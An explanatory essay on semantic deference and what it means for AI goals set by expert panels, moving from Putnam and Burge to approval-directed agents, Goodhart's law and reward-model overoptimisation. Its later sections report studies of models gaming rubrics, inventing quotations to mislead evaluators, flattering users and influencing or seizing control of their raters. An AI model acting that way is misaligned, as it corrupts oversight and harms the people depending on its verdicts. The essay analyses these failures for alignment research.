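# Semantic deference when an AI knows more than the experts

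## How experts can fix what a goal refers to

Semantic deference is the use of a word to refer to whatever other people, usually experts, refer to with it. Someone who can't tell one skin tumour from another can still ask a doctor about "melanoma", and the question is about melanoma. The idea grew out of 1970s philosophy of language. It now matters for engineering too, because people give AI systems goals whose content they leave to specialists. A hospital that instructs a system to "treat this disease" relies on pathologists, the doctors who diagnose from tissue, rather than on a definition to settle which patients have it. Nobody needs to ask exactly what the goal refers to as long as the pathologists know more than the system. Once the system knows more than they do, what the pathologists say about a patient can differ from what they were trying to find out, and the system may be the only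 one able to notice.

### Gold, elms and arthritis

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in 1975 that most people who use the word "gold" cannot tell gold from a good imitation, yet the word still refers only to gold when they use it. Some members of the community know how to test the metal, and everyone else can consult them when in doubt. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He said his idea of an elm was exactly the same as his idea of a beech, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms.

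Putnam's word "elm" and a botanist's share an extension, which is everything the word correctly applies to. It includes elms that nobody has ever seen and elms that every passer-by has mistaken for beeches. (Putnam called this notion an idealisation, since most everyday words have borderline cases.) The extension need not match what anyone says, including experts, because it depends on what the word *correctly* applies to. Water was H2O in 1750, before any chemist knew it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the same is true of diseases. Doctors identify a disease by its symptoms and assume that something causes them, such as a microorganism, and that cause makes the disease what it is even before anyone has found it.

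Burge (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*. He imagines a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

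Burge then imagines a second community, where physicians, lexicographers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. The patient has the same body, medical history and pains, and has heard the same words in the same order. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he uses the word as his community does, and what he says may well be true. But he has no thoughts about arthritis, because nobody around him has a word for that narrower family of diseases, or at least he has never learned one. Since nothing inside the patient differs between the two stories, what he is thinking about depends partly on the people around him.

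Burge made similar arguments about water and sofas, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces them to the shared premise that a person can have thoughts about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. People often think about electrons while being wrong about them. The premise matters for goals because it applies to experts too. If a layperson can have a disease in mind while holding false beliefs about it, so can a panel of specialists.

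The philosopher Gabriel Segal disputes Burge's reading of the story. In a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he finds it odd to credit someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh with the concept of arthritis. He thinks the patient has a different concept, one for which English has no word, and mistakenly attaches it to the word "arthritis". If the same applied to an AI system, a goal phrased in the experts' vocabulary could end up being about a private category of the system's that is close to the experts' category but not identical. The patient's behaviour counts somewhat against Segal. When the doctor corrects him, the patient doesn't say that he meant something else, but accepts that he was wrong about the thing they were both discussing. If a system responds to correction in the same way, its makers have some reason to think that they and the system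 are talking about the same thing. This is far from proof, since Segal could answer that the patient drops one concept and picks up another on the spot.

### Experts who detect and experts who decide

Assayers test metal to detect gold. If every assayer took a certain alloy for gold, they would all be wrong, and a better test could show it. By contrast, "arthritis" covers more in Burge's second community because its members apply the word more widely, not because they have discovered something about joints and thighs.

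Non-experts also have that second power. Parents can name a child Alfred, and some group of people, nobody quite knows who, gave English the word "woke". In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Burge stipulates the different usage, and that doctors appear in his example only because the word is a medical one. They also note that neither Putnam nor Burge uses the word "deference" in the famous papers, although textbooks routinely credit both with a theory of it. They argue that reference doesn't need deference at all.

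There are experts who do decide, though, and medicine has plenty of them. When a medical association lowers the blood-pressure reading at which hypertension begins, some people have hypertension the next morning whose arteries are just as they were. It would make no sense to tell the association that it had been mistaken about those people the day before. A system with a better blood-pressure gauge could correct individual readings, but no gauge, however good, could show that the line itself sits in the wrong place. (One could still argue that a different line would save more lives. That is an argument for a new decision.)

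A system that knows more than the experts therefore has many grounds for disputing those who detect what a term refers to, but few for disputing those who decide it. Real specialties involve both jobs. A pathologist at a microscope is mostly detecting, while the committee that wrote the classification the pathologist uses had to make some choices. Burge's doctor does neither, because he only passes on a convention found in any dictionary.

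### Four kinds of deference

Cappelen and Deutsch define the two kinds of deference that people most often confuse. Epistemic deference is assigning high credence to what the experts say on a subject. Semantic deference is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use a term. In *Outsourcing Concepts*, O'Madagain describes semantic deference in terms of thought, with other people's minds fixing the content of some of one's own concepts.

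Epistemic deference (believing what experts say) and semantic deference (using a word to mean what they mean by it) can each occur without the other. Some of the world's best arthritis specialists speak only Mandarin and have never heard the English word "arthritis". An English speaker would do well to believe what they say about inflamed joints, but, as Cappelen and Deutsch argue, it's hard to see how they could have any say over what the English word means. Conversely, a researcher may think that specialists misdiagnose half their patients and still use the specialists' word for the disease with their meaning. The researcher has to, because if the two sides meant different things by the word, the researcher's claim of misdiagnosis wouldn't contradict the specialists. An AI system that disagrees with experts about a disease is in the same position. It can give up epistemic deference, but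 it has to keep semantic deference for its disagreement to be with them.

Epistemic deference also comes in different strengths. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, which is about when people should believe machines, Lange (2025) distinguishes between replacing one's own reasons with an authority's output and adding that output to them as one more reason. The distinction applies just as well when a machine defers to a panel of doctors.

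Practical deference is letting the experts' decision stand in action, whatever one believes about the case. An employee who carries out the manager's plan while thinking a different plan better defers practically and in no other way. It is tempting to treat this as a consequence of epistemic deference (people leave decisions to those they believe), and under some conditions it is one. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, set out those conditions. Let $\pi$ be the probabilities of whoever might delegate, and let $\mathbb{E}(X)$ be what the adviser expects some quantity $X$ to be. The delegator *totally trusts* the adviser if

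$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. In words: on learning that the adviser expects at least $t$, the delegator expects at least $t$ too. A theorem that Herrmann and colleagues take over from earlier work then links belief to action. If both parties want the same things and face the same choices, the delegator is willing to hand over every possible decision exactly when total trust holds.

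One of their examples shows why delegating can help. The delegator considers two possible states of the world equally likely. A bet on the right state wins one unit and a bet on the wrong one loses one unit, so the delegator's expected gain from choosing alone is zero. The adviser gives the true state a probability of 80% in one case and 90% in the other, so it bets correctly either way, and delegating is certain to win one unit.

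Herrmann and colleagues have in mind a person delegating to an AI, but their theorem applies equally to an AI delegating to experts. Suppose the AI leaves decisions to the experts because it trusts their beliefs. Once it knows enough more than they do, total trust fails, and there is at least one possible decision that the AI would rather make itself. If the AI and the experts can also differ in values, willingness to delegate every decision requires near-perfect agreement in values as well as trust in beliefs. Practical deference therefore needs some basis other than the experts being right if it is supposed to continue after they no longer know more than the AI.

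### "Gloobish"

The fourth kind, metasemantic deference, is easiest to see with a made-up word. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a diagnostic machine that flashes a red light when it finds a member of a category for which people have no word. To talk about the category, people introduce the word "gloobish" and let the machine determine what the word stands for.

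They can do this in two ways. They can stipulate that "gloobish" *means* "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". The machine is then part of the definition. Cappelen and Dever reserve the name "semantic deference" for this case, which is narrower than the general sense above. Or they can use the machine to find the property and then let it drop out of the meaning. If the machine is in fact picking out property P, "gloobish" means P and nothing more. That is metasemantic deference: deference that settles which property a word stands for without being part of the word's meaning. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words the meanings they have.)

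The same things count as gloobish either way unless the machine changes. Let $f(w)$ be the feature that the machine picks out in a situation $w$, and let $@$ be the actual situation when people introduced the word. If the machine is part of the definition, a thing is gloobish in $w$ if it has $f(w)$. If people used the machine only to find the property, a thing is gloobish in $w$ if it has $f(@)$, which is P, even if the machine has changed.

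Suppose P is infection with a parasite, and someone instructs a powerful system to reduce the number of gloobish patients to zero. If "gloobish" means P, the system has to get rid of the parasite. If the machine is part of the definition, the system could instead rewire the machine to pick out a feature that no patient has. No patient would then be gloobish, but they would all be as sick as before. A cruder definition, "whatever the machine flags", is even worse, because unscrewing the red bulb would be enough. The person who gave the instruction wanted neither outcome, but while the machine was running normally, they had no reason to notice which goal they had given.

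Cappelen and Dever have a different objection to definitional deference, which is that it is too easy. Anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain line of Greek means, without understanding a word of Greek, and ends up with little more than a quotation. They want metasemantic deference instead, but they are unsure how to achieve it between people and machines. Perhaps deferring involves thinking that the other party knows more about the subject, and AI systems may not be suitable objects of that attitude. The first half of this worry is more serious when the AI is the one deferring, because a system that has overtaken its experts no longer thinks that they know more.

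In the gloobish story, Cappelen and Dever suppose that the machine "is in fact picking out property P". This leaves a further gap when the experts are a panel of doctors, who make mistakes, because someone has to say which property they are in fact picking out. It could be the disease, which they sometimes miss, or something like "looks diseased to these particular pathologists", which they never miss. Their record of verdicts fits both descriptions.

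### A panel, 1,000 samples and three systems

Suppose a panel of pathologists judges 1,000 tissue samples, of which exactly 100 are diseased. The disease has a single underlying cause, so there is a fact about whether each sample is diseased. The panel catches 90 of the diseased samples and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones. It therefore makes 55 errors, for an accuracy of 94.5%. These numbers are invented but plausible. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites a miss rate of up to 12% for breast cancers at initial mammography in the United States.

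A system that knows only the panel's track record should already defer with care. The panel flags 135 samples, and 90 of them are diseased, so the system should have a credence of two thirds that a flagged sample is diseased. Of the 865 samples the panel clears, 10 are diseased, a little over 1%.

Three AI systems now judge the same samples. System A copies the panel's judgment every time. System B tracks the disease, so it disagrees with the panel on exactly the 55 samples the panel got wrong. System C also disagrees with the panel on 55 samples, but the panel was right about all of them. It clears 45 diseased samples that the panel caught and flags 10 healthy ones that the panel cleared. System C therefore makes 110 errors, including all 55 of the panel's.

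| System | Agreement with the panel | Accuracy about the disease | Diseased samples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 94.5% | 90 of 100 |
| B | 94.5% | 100% | 100 of 100 |
| C | 94.5% | 89% | 45 of 100 |

Scoring the systems by agreement with the panel ranks A first and B and C equal. Breaking the score down doesn't separate B from C, because each flags 100 samples, shares 90 of those flags with the panel, and clears 45 samples that the panel flagged. If $k$ of a system's 55 disagreements fall on samples where the panel was wrong, its accuracy is $(890 + 2k)/1000$. An agreement score of 94.5% is therefore compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 89% to 100%, and only someone who already has the last two columns of the table can tell where a system falls in that range.

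A version of this problem arose at a large American hospital. Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months in 2019 in its radiology department while managers assessed five machine-learning tools. All five had high accuracy figures, which measured how well each tool matched labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The managers, most of them practising radiologists, came to blame the labels, which recorded experts' conclusions but left out the methods experts use to handle doubtful cases. Five tools at one hospital can't show how common the problem is, and the systems are now old, but accuracy figures based on expert labels still measure only agreement with those labels. Better evidence is sometimes available. Biopsies and long-term patient records can help check the reading of a suspicious mammogram, but there was no absolute measure for checking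 a tool that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand x-ray, and further tests could add little.

A's perfect agreement also has two possible explanations. A may aim only to match the panel, or it may aim to detect the disease and accept the panel's verdict on every sample because it has no better evidence. The two versions of A behave identically on these 1,000 samples. If both were given a better test, the first would go on copying the panel, while the second would become something like B. They differ in their target, meaning what their objective is about, rather than in their evidence about that target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same distinction for alignment in general, between what the target should be and how anyone can assess alignment with it. It adds that people must fix the target in advance, because otherwise they can describe almost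 any bad outcome afterwards as one they never intended. In the panel's case, they must fix it before the system reports that 55 of the verdicts are wrong.

There are three candidates for the target, and they divide over those 55 samples.

One possible target is the expert verdict, meaning what the panel actually says about a case. With this target, the system makes no mistake on the 55 samples when it treats the 45 healthy patients whom the panel flagged and leaves the 10 sick ones untreated.

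The corrected verdict is what the panel would say, or does say, after someone removes specified errors and gaps in its knowledge. The system's behaviour depends on which corrections are specified. Suppose the 45 false alarms come from a staining fault that the pathologists would recognise once someone pointed it out, while the 10 missed samples show an unusual form of the disease that they would still reject after seeing every laboratory result. Then the system reverses the verdicts on the 45 false alarms and keeps those on the 10 missed samples.

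The last candidate is the underlying kind, the real category the experts were trying to pick out and may have misidentified. With this target, all 55 verdicts are errors. The 45 patients need no treatment and the 10 do, including any whom a fully informed panel would still turn away. The choice of target doesn't settle whether the system may act on that while the panel objects, which is a matter of practical deference.

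## Aiming at what the experts say

The hospital can check whether a system matches the expert panel by comparing its answers with the panel's 1,000 judgments on file. It can't check the same way whether the system is right about the disease, because nobody at the hospital knows which 55 of those judgments are wrong.

Aiming at the verdict also leaves authority with people. The panel settles what counts as success, so the system has no grounds to claim that it serves the hospital's goal better than the staff do. A system that aims at the disease can make that claim when it disagrees with the pathologists, and it may be right. A hospital that only wants the system to match the verdicts also doesn't have to say which property the panel is picking out with the word "diseased".

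Aiming at the experts' verdicts seems to do little harm when a system only labels samples, but the experts' errors matter much more when it also chooses what to do. System A labels the samples that arrive by copying the panel, so it adds no errors to those that patients already live with. A system with the instruction "treat this disease" also has to choose what to do, often from a very large number of options, and if verdicts are its target, it will do whatever the experts rate highest.

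### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a proposal of this kind in the mid-2010s. He imagined an agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate the action after considering it at length, and then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent picks actions for the outcomes they lead to. (He had in mind what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, so the proposal already goes a little way from the plain verdict towards a corrected one.)

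A goal-directed chess program plays moves that win, while Arthur plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, so Arthur can't play better than Hugh can judge. Christiano accepted that loss because he expected approval-direction to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and someone soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would change the goal. Arthur also commits its designers to very little in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what Hugh would approve of, and if Hugh approves of a new design or a wiser overseer, Arthur accepts it.

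Much depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this problem by giving ratings that reflect how bad a collapse would be. A panel that answers only "diseased" or "healthy" is rating in the same all-or-nothing way, so a system that aims at its answers gets no information about which mistakes would kill someone.

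Recent theory gives some support to rating actions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing virtually any fixed consequentialist objective ends in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. The result doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly. However, an outcome-based objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which Marklund and colleagues see as the great promise of superintelligence. Rating actions loses this advantage, because Hugh can only approve steps that look sensible to him.

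Some developers have tried to combine task performance with human judgment. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discussed MONA, a training method that, at every step, adds a reward for how well the system has just done at the task to a reward for how much sense humans think the step makes in the long run. The task reward is often zero until the work is finished, so until then the system is guided mostly by human approval.

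### Selecting what the experts get wrong

A system that aims at favorable verdicts from experts can get them for bad options in three ways. It can find options that the experts happen to misjudge, present an option so that they misjudge it, or change the experts. Finding misjudged options requires no deception or contact with the experts. It happens whenever a system searches through many options and keeps the one with the best score.

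Let $V$ be the true value of an option and $X$ the experts' error about it, so that the option's score is $S = V + X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who sees only that an option scored $s$ has no way to tell the two parts apart, because they have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way. The expected value of each part must therefore be the same, and since the parts add up to $s$, each is $s/2$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for unequal variances, which for means of zero is

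$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\, s.$$

If the error has variance 4 instead of 1, only a fifth of the score is real.

If the system searches 1,000 possible treatments and picks the one the experts rate highest, that treatment's score will average about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. A perfect judge would have found a treatment with a true value of about 3.2. The experts are unbiased, since their errors average out to zero over all 1,000 treatments, but they overrate the chosen treatment by as much as its true value. A good track record on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the experts' verdict on a case that a system picked because the verdict was so good.

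Still, 2.3 is much better than the zero expected from a random choice, and in this model a higher score always means a higher expected true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that this remains true when value and error are correlated, provided both are normal and value varies more than error does. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the expected true value is $-s/4$, so the options that the experts like best are worse than average.

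### Errors with heavy tails

A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, but they may be more common in expert ratings. Most slips are small, but occasionally an expert encounters something unlike anything they have seen before and gets it wildly wrong. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if $e^{ax}\Pr(X > x) \to \infty$ for every $a > 0$.

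Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what selection does with errors of this kind. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) They again take the score to be $V + X$, with value and error independent, and let the system accept only options that score at least $t$. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stricter sense than the one above, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

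$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[V] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The right-hand side is the true value of an option picked at random. In the limit, then, all that searching gains nothing.

For example, suppose true value is still normal with variance 1, but the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ (for $x$ of at least 1). True value alone reaches 10 in fewer than one case in $10^{23}$, while error alone does so in one case in 1,000. Almost every option that scores 10 or more therefore does so because of error, and the expected true value of these options is only about 0.3. Among options that score at least 100, it is about 0.03. When the errors were normal, the corresponding figures were about 5 and 50. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, harder selection raises expected true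 value without limit.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when a system ends up no better than chance, and strong when pushing the measure further harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of true value. In their example, the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options, and harder selection drives true value down to its minimum. Oddly, true value reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter.

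The direct evidence on whether real verdicts have heavy-tailed errors concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one AI model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then train another model on its scores instead of asking people every time. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, with one ambiguous case, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

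Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the reassuring theorem needs value and error to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues say that in practice they seem not to be. They describe, in effect, experts who judge excellent and terrible options perfectly but make normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones, where true value lies between −1 and 1. These experts are unbiased at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling options with large upward errors, so hard selection can't push expected true value above 1. Something similar could easily hold for a pathology panel, which will rarely go wrong on textbook cases.

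### What happens in training

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

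As the optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To measure how far a model had moved from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities shift. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold scores followed

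$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ correctly. Larger proxies and more labels postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything.

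Independent normal errors can't produce a curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that move away from anything the proxy saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The gold model stands in for the experts and the proxy predicts what they would say, so the decline shows a system that stops tracking the experts' verdicts. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't cover a further gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want.

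Later work has filled in the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the result depends on the amount of feedback, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in gold score grew roughly as

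$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The law fitted very well (R² from 97% to 99%), and they also derived it from a simple model of choosing among options with normally distributed values. It makes expert feedback look expensive. To double a gain that 1,000 comparisons support, a developer would need the logarithm to be four times as large, which means about a trillion comparisons.

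The curve doesn't have to rise and then fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is too high by the same amount for every answer, it ranks the answers perfectly and selection does no harm. Selection does harm when the errors favour some kind of behaviour that optimisation can find. In one case the paper cites, a single change to a model's instructions raised the score for how well its stated reasons matched the reference reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the right vocabulary, but it identified defects no more precisely than before. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into its model of an AI judge, whose score is true quality plus bias plus noise. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality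 stalls or falls.

The closest experiment to the panel example is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions, while another AI model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to that question. Three stronger AI judges from different companies, which played no part in the training, assessed the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the checker that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at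 step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

These results show only that better checking helps. Mahmoud and colleagues also had three outside judges compare the medical model trained with the strong checker to the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less correct, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised mistakes or other undesirable content, so a checker that applied the criteria faithfully still rewarded worse answers. All the judges were AI models, and each configuration had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings. But the results do show the gap that Gao and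 colleagues left out, between what the stated criteria reward and what a judge wants on reflection.

### Presenting cases so that the experts err

A system can also change how a case looks to the experts. It might crop suspicious cells out of an image, or write a report that makes a poor treatment sound like standard practice. It needn't intend to mislead anyone, because training on approval rewards whatever wins approval.

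Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with rewards from models of human judgment. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

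| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented quotations and statistics to support wrong answers, and they argued more consistently than before. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. It was also harder to read, so the evaluators had little besides their tests to judge it by. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and still made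 more mistakes.

This became a standard piece of evidence that training on approval teaches models to deceive, but part of it has not held up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the study's code, which cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages, and the trained model responded by giving the same letter about 98% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the language model and the reward model the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only the passage task with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of its prompts.

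The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the study still shows that a persuasive wrong answer can fool a person in a hurry. It no longer shows that ordinary training produces such answers, at least not when the truth is available and the reward depends on it. But the flawed version may be more instructive about a system that knows more than its experts. A reward model that can't see the passage is like a panel that can't see what the system sees, in that both can only reward what sounds right. The analogy is imperfect, since Wen and colleagues' model also lacked the facts. And in one of the re-runs, the newer model still had to work with the cut passages. It learned almost nothing, but it didn't become less accurate in pursuit of reward.

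Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general incentive, and they say misleading behaviour has already occurred in products whose developers optimised for user feedback. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) suggests what such feedback might favour. It compared two versions of a chatbot, one made deliberately more sycophantic. On questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the sycophantic version more validating in 90% of trials but more accurate in only 23%. A human annotator mostly agreed with the judge. If the people giving feedback like validation, they will reward the wrong version. Pathologists reading slides presumably care less about validation than novices do, but a report that confirms their first impression can still sway them.

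### Changing the experts

A system that drafts the panel's guidelines, plans its training or recommends new members can raise its future scores by making the panel easier to please, without misrepresenting any samples. If the target is whatever the panel says at the time, the system can influence the target, just as it could when someone defined "gloobish" as whatever the machine picks out, except that a panel is easier to influence without anyone noticing.

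Christiano designed Arthur to have no reason to tamper with Hugh. Suppose Hugh would rate action X at 0.5 and action Y at 0.6, but taking X would make Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings. A system that maximizes the rating it actually receives takes X, because it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the two actions under the same beliefs about Hugh. If it predicts that it will take X, it puts the ratings at 0.7 for X and 0.8 for Y. Otherwise it puts them at 0.5 and 0.6. Y is ahead by 0.1 whatever Arthur predicts, so Arthur takes Y.

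One loophole remains when Arthur learns from ratings that arrive later. If Arthur expects to seize control of the ratings and then give that action full marks, seizing control has a high expected rating, and the expectation can be self-fulfilling. Outsiders might also try to exploit this by threatening or promising to take over the ratings themselves. Making each action too small to contain a whole takeover may help. But the protection depends on building the agent as Christiano described. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect high ratings over a long period is much more like the one that takes X.

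### Freezing, predicting and holding back

Defenders of verdicts can answer the problem of a changing panel by fixing a date. The target is then what the panel as it stood on that date would say, so the system gains nothing by influencing its members afterwards. This is like letting "gloobish" stand for what the machine *actually* picked out when people introduced the word. But fixing a date doesn't remove the errors the panel was already making. The system can still search for those errors, and nobody can correct them because the target no longer changes.

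Freezing also rules out fresh feedback, one of the few things known to help. Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers split a training run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the final gold score goes up by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. The theorem from Marklund and colleagues also applies, because frozen verdicts are a fixed objective. Designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want before a system could safely pursue a score based on those verdicts with great competence. Freezing also undermines the best argument for using verdicts,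 because authority stays with a past panel and the pathologists who work at the hospital today have no more say over the target than anyone else.

Another reply is to aim at what the panel would predictably say about an untampered sample, seen in standard conditions, with no report from the system and no previous contact between the system and the panel. Cropping images, writing persuasive reports and pressuring the pathologists then no longer help. The hospital can check the predictions by sending a random selection of samples to the real panel. For all other samples, however, it no longer has a target that anyone can look up, and it depends on the predictor being right in the unusual cases where a search will end up.

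The proxies of Gao and colleagues failed in those cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, had a more drastic worry, which Christiano relayed on the website Arbital. A system that learns to predict human approval might learn a rule such as "people approve of whatever maximises expected utility", with its own notion of utility. The rule could fit every case so far and then lead the system to recommend something disastrous. Christiano was more optimistic that such systems would be robust. Random checks would catch a predictor that goes wrong on ordinary samples, but they would help much less with one that goes wrong only on actions nobody has yet considered.

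Someone also has to decide what counts as tampering. A better stain changes what the pathologists say, but few people would call it tampering. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, deliberately changes the conditions to get better verdicts. Allowing each such change moves the target closer to the corrected verdict.

The last reply is to limit how hard the system optimises. In the model with normal errors this loses value, because more selection is always better. If the gold score peaks and then falls, stopping in time is plainly right, and Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and gives valuable results. The right amount is hard to find. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the permitted KL divergence grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues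 found a stopping signal in the trained model by measuring how much its answers change when it can see the rubric. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, whereas the training score under the weak checker never gave a reason to stop. Both methods can show when a system is diverging from its judges, but not when the judges are wrong about the disease.

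The usual way to limit how much training changes a system is to subtract from its reward a penalty for KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail altogether. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, if errors again exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, a model that produces outputs with errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 times raises its average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of less than 0.002. The penalty is tiny because almost all of the model's outputs are the same as before, yet the extra score comes entirely from error.

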